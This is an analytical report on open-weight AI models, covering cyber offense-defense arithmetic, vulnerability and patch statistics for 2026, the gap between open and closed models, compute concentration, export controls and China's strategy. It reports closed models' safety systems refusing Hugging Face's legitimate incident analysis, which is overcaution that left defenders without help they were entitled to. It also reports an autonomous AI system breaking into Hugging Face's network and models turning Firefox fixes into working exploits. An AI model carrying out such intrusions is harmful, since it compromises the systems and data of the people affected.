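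In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take some territory by the cost of the forces defending it. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favor.

A moderate advantage for attackers can do more harm than a big one. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two countries choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they have to spend a lot on deterrence and the wars that still happen are large. When attackers have a high advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and cheaper.

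Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that a single ratio can mislead, because the balance may change as both sides spend more. An invader can go around a wall that covers half a border, but not one twice as long. They think France might have done notably better against Germany in 1940 if both countries had spent twice as much, because cost seems to have been one reason the French fortifications didn't cover the Belgian border.

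They expect a similar pattern in many conflicts. At low levels of spending, extra effort helps attackers, who can concentrate on places the defender hasn't covered. At high levels, it helps the defender, who has already covered nearly everything. They don't expect this of every weapon, and think missile defense is probably an exception.

### A program with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to software. In their simplest model, a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them, and defenders find and fix D. If the two sides search independently, attackers are left with A × (N − D)/N flaws they can use.

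Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has the same chance, x, of finding any particular one. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100x(1 − x). If defenders fix only a share r of the flaws they find, the number is 100x(1 − rx).

At x = 0.5, for example, each side finds 50 flaws, and defenders have found 25 of the attackers' 50. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers still have 25 flaws to use. If they fix only 30%, they close 7.5 of the attackers' flaws and leave 42.5.

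| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers find | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if defenders fix 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 65.7 |

Better tools help attackers until each side finds a share x = 1/(2r) of the flaws, where r is the share of found flaws that defenders fix. After that, better tools help defenders. If defenders fix everything they find, the turning point comes when each side finds half the flaws. If they fix 80%, it comes at about 63%. If they fix half or less, such as 30%, every improvement in the tools leaves attackers with more flaws to use.

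The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of releasing a model. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and defenders have a closed model that finds 90% of them while attackers have older tools that find 10%. If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers have one usable flaw, and releasing a model as good as the defenders' raises that to 9. If defenders fix only 30% of the flaws they find, the release raises the number from 7.3 to 65.7. The model is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference in harm comes from how many flaws defenders fix.

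Real searches aren't independent, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that overlap helps the defender. People who run the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. If each side finds 50 flaws and 40 of them are the same, complete repair leaves attackers with 10 usable flaws, compared with 25 if the searches were independent. This is a good argument for both sides having the same model, but it depends on repair. If defenders repair only 30% of the flaws they find, the overlap lowers the number of usable flaws only from 42.5 to 38.

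The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. In the long run, defenders win only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also treats all flaws as equal, though one may be harmless and another may let a stranger take over the computer.

Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a broader objection. "The balance" can mean the temptation to attack, the damage or the difficulty, and Lohn doubts that it is very useful to ask which side is ahead. The goal is to push the balance towards defense, wherever it stands now. In the flaw model, that mostly means raising r.

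### Knowledge without a patch

Software favors defenders more than most fields do, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that other fields are like it. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI held back the full version in 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students then built and published their own copy to show that withholding it was futile, and other researchers argued that defenders needed such models to study the threat.

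Shevlane and Dafoe recognized these as the usual arguments for publishing software flaws. The arguments work well for software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users over the internet.

Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Open knowledge helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, where plans for enriching uranium help a country build a bomb but don't help anyone design a bunker.

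Before publishing something, a researcher has to ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good defense exists, and how hard it would be to get that defense to everyone who needs it. The people who gain most from a publication are those who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A scientific paper helps people who are nearly experts, ready-made code helps the less skilled, and a model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train one.

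Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This addresses companies each citing their competitors to justify publishing, though it could also lead a careful lab to withhold something that is about to become public anyway.

For AI, they concluded tentatively that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can write a patch that stops people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that spots fakes might help, but forgers can train their systems to get past it, and using it on phone calls might mean monitoring everybody's. (Their analysis covers only security, and leaves out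 the other benefits of open research.)

### Does the same gun protect the victim?

Defenders can't patch against a gun design either. Knowing how an FGC-9 works doesn't help anyone make a bulletproof vest. The design protects a potential victim only if he also makes the gun, keeps it within reach and gets a chance to use it, while the attacker chooses the time and place.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there would be 100 shootings without the files and that the files add 10 more. If armed victims stop one in five of the shootings aimed at them, about 45% of potential victims would have to be armed to bring the number back down to 100. This leaves out any suicides, accidents and thefts that would result from arming so many people.

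Deterrence could lower the 45%, since some people may decide not to attack if they think the victim might shoot back. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for a similar effect with nuclear weapons, where an attacker has to fear retaliation, but a hidden gun deters only people who suspect the victim has one.

Myanmar's militias are the exception because they were the attackers. The army couldn't guard every police station strongly, so the militias' raids exploited the kind of gap in defenses that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, which helped the side that most outsiders wanted to win. In American cities, attackers usually exploit such a gap by targeting unarmed people on the street.

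### Biology

Biology worries people because defense can be slow. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV had no vaccine at the time they wrote. Even with a good vaccine, health workers have to reach people one at a time, so protection spreads more slowly than a software update.

Defenders' speed matters because infections multiply. If a new germ starts with 10 cases and the number doubles every week with nothing to slow it, there are about 10,000 cases after 10 weeks and 10 million after 20. A vaccine ready in 10 weeks instead of 20 arrives when the outbreak is a thousandth of the size. AI that speeds up vaccine work could therefore help defenders a lot, but only if testing, manufacturing and delivery speed up too.

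A better model may not be enough to protect defenders. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), warn that even a very capable protein-predicting model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In software, by contrast, a defender with a stronger model can expect to find most of the vulnerabilities the attacker finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology already favors attackers and that AI may increase that advantage. Amodei argued the same in his July reply to the open letter.

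The evidence that biology favors attackers is thin, since it consists of one study and some plausible reasoning, with no list of recent attacks to check them against. The claim also mostly concerns what happens once somebody has a dangerous germ. Making one still requires a laboratory, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out, whereas a person can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. So biology has chokepoints that software lacks, but if they fail, the damage is much harder to repair than in software.

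### The flaws of 2026

The evidence comes from software, because researchers give each publicly known flaw a number, called a CVE, in a shared catalog. By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

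VulnCheck reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If that share really is steady, the number they exploit has roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 flaws to about 1,400 of 100,222.

The calculation is rough. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks both counts, does not divide one by the other because more organizations can now register flaws, which accounts for part of the catalog's growth. Evidence of an attack can also take months to appear, so the true share for flaws recorded this autumn may turn out higher. The calculation also counts a flaw that attackers used once the same as one they used against ten thousand companies.

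Flaws found with AI don't seem to be unusually attractive to attackers. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). In July, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026). That may already be out of date, because by the end of September Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) described a measurable change in the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

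### Found but not fixed

The best public record of repairs comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use Claude Mythos, a closed model, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source programs to the people who maintain the code, and it keeps a public ledger.

On November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

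The ledger marks 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, or 0.6%, but that rate is unfair to the maintainers because they hadn't heard about most of the findings. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 findings reported to maintainers by the same date, of which 629, or about 12%, had been patched. The dashboard's count of patches is nearly three times the ledger's.

Some of the reports were also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. Anthropic says the 3,225 reports it sent directly may also include false alarms. If the same share of those were wrong, maintainers would have fixed about 19% of the real flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger doesn't count flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so the repair rate for all software is probably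 higher.

For open-source projects, though, both 12% and 19% are well below the half that defenders must fix, under the flaw model, before better tools can ever favor the defense. If each side found 90 of 100 flaws and defenders fixed 12% of theirs, attackers could use about 80 of the 90 they found. Maintainers will get to more of the recent reports in time, but findings are accumulating much faster than fixes.

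The delay matters because defenders have only a limited head start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before everyone has something similar. Open-source maintainers reached the 12% in the first seven months of Glasswing.

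Developers can lengthen defenders' head start, but so far not by much. In August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A security fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Firefox's developers publish code changes before they release the update, and those changes show where the flaw was. The research group Epoch AI used the AI model GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to its *Open-weight models*.

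Anthropic has responded to the faster pace by giving software makers less time to fix flaws before it discloses them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if nobody else finds it in the meantime, which is less likely when many people have good models. But if an overworked maintainer misses the shorter deadline, users are exposed to a flaw that everyone can read about.

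### Organizations that don't update

A patch also does nothing until somebody installs it. Murphy and Stone think the argument about scaling fits companies like Google, which will spend whatever security takes, but fails for most others. They call these others "trailing-edge organizations", meaning ones with old software, few security staff and slow updates. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor login. The 30% repair rate in the table may therefore be realistic for an ordinary company, even when its suppliers fix every flaw.

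Small firms have often taken a reasonable risk in neglecting security, because skilled attackers are scarce and small targets aren't worth their time. Suppose breaking into a small clinic earns an attacker $300 on average but takes a day of skilled work that costs $1,000, so nobody tries. If a model can do most of the work for $50, the clinic becomes a target even though its defenses haven't changed.

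AISI's cost figures suggest that this is getting closer. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost roughly $85 with two closed Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier model. But GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

Murphy and Stone expect these companies to spend more only after attacks have hurt them. Their customers will bear part of the harm, since a company that leaks personal data is rarely liable for all of it. However, many small firms run on phones and online services that large suppliers update for them, so repair of those products can be nearly complete without the firms doing anything.

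### Hugging Face, from the defenders' side

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal data and login credentials. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* attributes the breach to OpenAI, a closed lab. Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, describes that summer's attacks as the work of frontier models still in development.

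Hugging Face already used language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, and that system caught the intrusion. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to leading closed models through the developers' paid services. The records were full of real attack commands, and the developers' safety systems, which can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests.

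So the staff ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They worked out what had happened, which credentials the intruder had touched and which activity was a decoy. This took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). No stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, though it says this isn't an argument against safety measures on closed models.

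*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay in favor of open models, argues that the episode reverses the usual warning, since a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed the defenders and an open one helped them. That is a fair description of this case, but GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it was permissive, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that its safeguards also allow it to help develop attacks. An attacker who downloads it gets the same help Hugging Face did.

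Closed developers could also fix the refusals by vetting companies in advance and letting those companies' security staff do this kind of work, much as Anthropic does with Glasswing's partners. That would still leave out any company that hadn't applied before the attack, and companies would have to send sensitive records to an outsider. But few small firms own machines that can run a model of this size. One reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether companies without them were "flapping in the breeze".

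Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated. The claim would be true if millions of organizations installed those systems. Hugging Face has engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, so it is a poor guide to what a clinic or a town council would do.

### Lambert's second thoughts

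Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects covers open models, had been arguing since April that people were exaggerating the danger, in articles such as *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Early in the autumn, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He thought the people who had predicted disaster had made a testable claim and would soon be proved wrong.

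A few weeks later, a run of critical flaws, which people called Black October, surfaced in widely used software, and billions of dollars were suspected stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he isn't a security expert. He expected an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

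He thinks that so far technology companies have had to work much harder but public services have not gone down, and he still sees a large difference between the two. He also stresses that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for instance, the victim still has to visit the attacker's website.

He changed his mind less than his title suggests, and the October flaws don't settle the argument about open models. Closed models were finding flaws too, and successful defensive searching would produce a surge in disclosures at first. If attacks spread to organizations that can't keep up with the repairs, that would be evidence against his view.

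An early sign of that came ten days after his article. OpenEMR is free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 health providers use, with records on more than 200 million patients. On November 8 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it and set up decoy copies in seven countries to see who would attack them. The first attacks came within 24 hours. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that over the next 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses, and that some of the attackers stole database passwords and installed backdoors. We can't tell from decoys how many real clinics the same people reached, or how many clinics had installed the fixes by then.

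## Who gains power when AI models are released openly?

Most people who download an AI model aren't planning to attack anyone. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which let anyone with enough hardware run a model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine weeks earlier. This greatly increased what those people could do. How much power they gained relative to others depends on how far open models trail closed ones and on who owns the other resources needed to use them.

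### How far behind are the open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the nine-week gap by taking Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. By December 3 the gap had grown from 64 days to 93 because no better open model had come out. Kimi had 337 points and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

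The gap therefore depends on when it is measured. If a new open model appears every 100 days and each one matches the closed models of 64 days earlier, the gap ranges from 64 to 164 days and averages about 114. Measuring just after a big release makes open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the gap between open and closed models over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's index and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

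Epoch's scores have margins of error, so it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It then used a lenient standard, under which an open model had caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Scott Alexander also put the gap at six months in August, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and expected it to last.

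The table compares the main estimates from 2026, including one by CAISI that the research company FutureSearch reports.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | General ability, average over five months | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, summer | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, via FutureSearch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
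| Raschka, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, on one day | 3 months |

Public tests probably overstate how good open models are. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues from experience that closed models are sturdier and more useful than open models with similar scores. Narrow tests can mislead even more. In July, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for coding web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), but Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's broader index when its weights came out.

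One bias works the other way, making the gap between open and closed models look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score is often a little lucky. As *How far behind are open models?* points out, closed models get more chances at an early lucky result because testers usually run more of them.

For general work, the best estimate of the gap between open and closed models in 2026 is probably four to six months. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

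Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen family. The best American one on Raschka's index is Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 175 days behind the closed models and about three months behind Kimi. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed models at its release in 2024, but Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its April 2026 model.

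### Cheaper training helps everyone, but the richest get there first

Even if nobody released any weights, AI abilities would still spread because training gets cheaper, as Pilz, Heim and Brown describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms also halved, every nine months, the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard. Together, those rates would make training about 13 times cheaper every two years. The cost of training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

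As the cost falls, more people can afford any given ability (the *access effect*), and everyone, including the richest developer, gets a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*).

Suppose training becomes ten times cheaper every two years. Training a model with ability X costs $1 billion today. Ability Y takes 100 times as much computation as X, and Z takes 100 times as much as Y. Three developers each spend a fixed amount on a training run.

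| Year | Cost of X | Leader, $1 billion | Company, $10 million | University lab, $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | X | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | $10 million | Y | X | nothing |
| 8 | $100,000 | Z | Y | X |

By year 8 the lab can do something that only the leader could do at the start. But the leader has moved on to Z and still gets 10,000 times as much computation as the lab. If the leader also doubles its spending every two years, as large developers had been doing according to Pilz, Heim and Brown, it gets 160,000 times as much. So ability has spread to everybody, but the lab's position relative to the leader is the same or worse.

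This pattern breaks down when there is little room left to improve at a task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that. If most useful office work needs only ability X, the lab will have caught up for most purposes by year 8. In direct contests, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a small lead matters a lot, because the side with a slightly better model can win most of the money.

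In the example, people can use only the models they train themselves. When a developer releases its weights, the lab gets X within months instead of eight years and pays nothing for the training. Open release therefore greatly speeds up the access effect but does little to the performance effect, since the leader still has the billion dollars that will get it to Y first.

Epoch's figures include an example of an open model catching up with a closed one using far less computation. Grok 4, a closed model from xAI, came out in July 2025 after a training run that Epoch puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, an estimate it labels speculative. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 reached a similar score in January 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. Part of the reduction may have come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A developer that relies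 on distillation can follow the leader with less computation but will struggle to overtake it.

### What the download doesn't include

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s, a data-center chip, and answering questions would take more memory still. A good gaming card with 24 gigabytes could hold less than 1% of them. But people can run smaller models at home, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

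Anyone who wants to run the largest models will usually have to rent computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most. The estimate misses some owners and rates chips by their top speed, which doesn't exactly match their usefulness in practice.

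Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29% over those seven quarters, but their computing power could still have grown. If the world total tripled, for example, theirs more than doubled. They would then be like the ten workshops that got better tools and still lost ground to the large firm.

Leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together were probably using less than half, though Epoch AI thinks the top labs' share may grow a lot within a few years.

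Skill at training models has spread further than chips have. Large developers hire many of the best researchers and have stopped publishing their methods. In 2019 OpenAI described how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing about GPT-4. Even so, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American frontier companies. Some Chinese training methods are now standard across the industry, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

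Alexander likes open models because they might let people be "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs", since a model on your own machine is your property. But he also notes that users can run an open model without being able to improve it the way its developer can. They can adapt it to a task, but the next generation has to come from someone with a large training budget. Users' independence is therefore real but temporary, because their model becomes more outdated until someone gives them a new one.

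No public estimate of the gap between open and closed models includes models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI notes that leading closed companies don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. If a company uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and open models match the public version three months later, the company's own staff are seven months ahead of people who use open models. A model good enough to help design the next one could widen that lead.

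### The US rule on rented chips

US export rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country's data center. A rule to stop this took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control agency in the Commerce Department, says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips.

A chip exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centers that work as a linked whole count as one.

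The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about seven months to do the computation that Epoch estimates went into training Kimi K2.5, and the leading models have improved a good deal since then. So Chinese companies can still rent enough for experiments, but they would struggle to train a leading model on what they can rent from one data center without a license. Data centers that already exceeded the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

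The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS worries that the chips will be diverted. It exempts many buyers headquartered in the US, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company could therefore install chips in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian competitor. A Brazilian university can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission, but a Brazilian company may need a US license to buy the chips to run it nationwide.

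In the same rule, BIS formally removed an earlier export control on certain AI model weights, which the government had said in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce. The US government now controls the chips but not the weights, which is close to what New York and California want to do with 3D printers. Chips are a much better chokepoint, because far fewer companies make advanced AI chips than make printers.

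We can use the rule to test the complements view. If rented chips were essential, Chinese open models should fall further behind during 2027. If the gap stays about the same, Chinese developers have probably found substitutes, such as more efficient training or Chinese chips. A funding shortage could also widen the gap, which would make the result harder to interpret. Interconnects expected Chinese open developers to run short of funds as early as late 2026 and their models to show the effects three to nine months later, just when the rule should start to matter.

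If the rule works, it will also slow down the open models that American companies use, since Chinese developers make the best ones.

### Who uses open models?

The clearest evidence that open models are widely used is the amount of text they process. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for paying customers, was handling over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August. Cloutier and colleagues think almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that Anthropic's customers pay for.

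The best-known business users of open models are large companies. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and Coinbase now use Chinese open models. Small firms use them too, but a large company can download the same file and has more engineers to adapt it. The download figures can't show whether small firms gained relative to large ones. That would require comparing their costs or market shares before and after they adopted open models.

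Many people adapt openly released models. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen. Some of these will be experiments that nobody uses, and one company's servers can download a model thousands of times, so counts of models and downloads exaggerate the number of people involved.

Open release gives researchers access to a model's weights, which they can't buy for closed models. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, requires this access. A university can study the internal workings of Kimi, whose weights are public, but can only send questions to Claude. Researchers also gain control, because the developer can't change or withdraw their copy of the model during an experiment. But free weights don't close the gap in computing power between universities and companies, which has widened.

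There is little evidence on how open models affect poorer countries. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of what open-weight models do for any economy. They cite a report by the code-sharing site GitHub that counted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. The report also described a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and suggested indirectly that open AI tools were part of the reason. If more programmers in Kenya used these tools, the country would gain ability, but that wouldn't show it had caught up with richer countries, where programmers got the tools at the same time.

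### Do open models keep prices down?

Open models are cheaper to use. AISI compared the costs of pairs of open and closed models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers. A researcher at the think tank Brookings estimates that Chinese open models offer about 90% of the ability of American ones at a fraction of the cost.

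It is harder to show that cheap open models push down the price of closed ones. Competition should have that effect, and Cloutier and colleagues report that investors worry about closed developers' profit margins. But by August 2026 Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion. Closed AI companies are still growing fast alongside free competitors, whereas record companies' sales started to fall the year after Napster launched.

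Prices would have fallen even without open models, because closed developers' costs have fallen too. If open models push prices down further, closed developers should have cut prices fastest for work that an open model can also do, such as routine coding, and more slowly for work that only the best model can do. The claim that open models hold prices down would be much stronger with evidence of that pattern.

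The claim about dependence holds up better. A customer who dislikes one host, such as Fireworks, can move the same model to another, which nobody can do with a closed model that only its developer controls. This protects customers if a single AI company raises prices or changes the product, but they still depend on the companies that own the chips.

Critics of open release reply that cloud and chip companies gain the most. In a made-up example, a customer pays $100 for a closed model, with $40 going to computing and $60 to the developer. A host then offers an equally good open model for half the price.

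| | Closed model | Open model, same use | Open model, twice the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Cloud and chip companies get | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Developer gets | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Host gets | $0 | $10 | $20 |

If the customer uses the model as much as before, he saves $50 and the cloud and chip companies gain nothing. If the lower price leads him to use it twice as much, they get twice the money, and he gets twice the work done for what he used to pay. In both cases, only the closed developer loses money. The critics are right only if cheaper models lead to much more use, which is plausible for something as new as AI.

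Amazon signed the open letter in July and has since published Ergo, but it also rents computers to Anthropic, so it can earn money whichever kind of model its customers prefer.

The five large companies' growing share of computing power fits the critics' account but doesn't prove it, because their share rose before the best open models of 2026 came out and much of the demand came from closed developers.

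### What does China gain?

Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's report on Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The USCC describes a feedback loop in which low prices and free weights bring in users, whose improvements attract more users.

Chinese companies have several reasons to give their models away. The first that *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) considers is that the models cost much less to train than American ones. Another is a shortage of computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think China is about two years behind the United States in computing power. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let them run the model on their own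 chips. Chinese chipmakers can also design their products around open models.

China gains influence when its open models spread, but not much direct control. Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi that runs in Ohio, read what its users type or raise its price. An American company with a closed model can do all of those things to its customers abroad, so a foreign government worried about dependence might prefer a Chinese open model. Chinese developers still choose how their models behave, including which topics they avoid, though a skilled user can try to retrain a model, as Perplexity did with R1. Over time, programmers who learn on Chinese models will probably build more tools for them.

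In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026), Daniels and Dohmen argue that the United States should counter this influence by supporting its own open models, encouraging permissive licenses and adjusting its export controls. Amazon's Ergo is a step in that direction.

China's government may not let its companies keep releasing all their models openly. On July 17, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, but he also called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep it secure. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a system in which companies can freely release basic models, but must pass a security review for frontier ones and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Foreign users would keep the copies they had already downloaded,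 but they would have to wait for developers in other countries to replace the models China held back. In early December, the best American open model was six months behind the best closed models.

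## Can a released AI model be controlled, and whom have such models harmed?

No government can easily withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, as the State Department found with the Liberator files in 2013. But model weights differ from gun files and songs, and some of those differences make weights easier to control.

### Weights, songs and gun files

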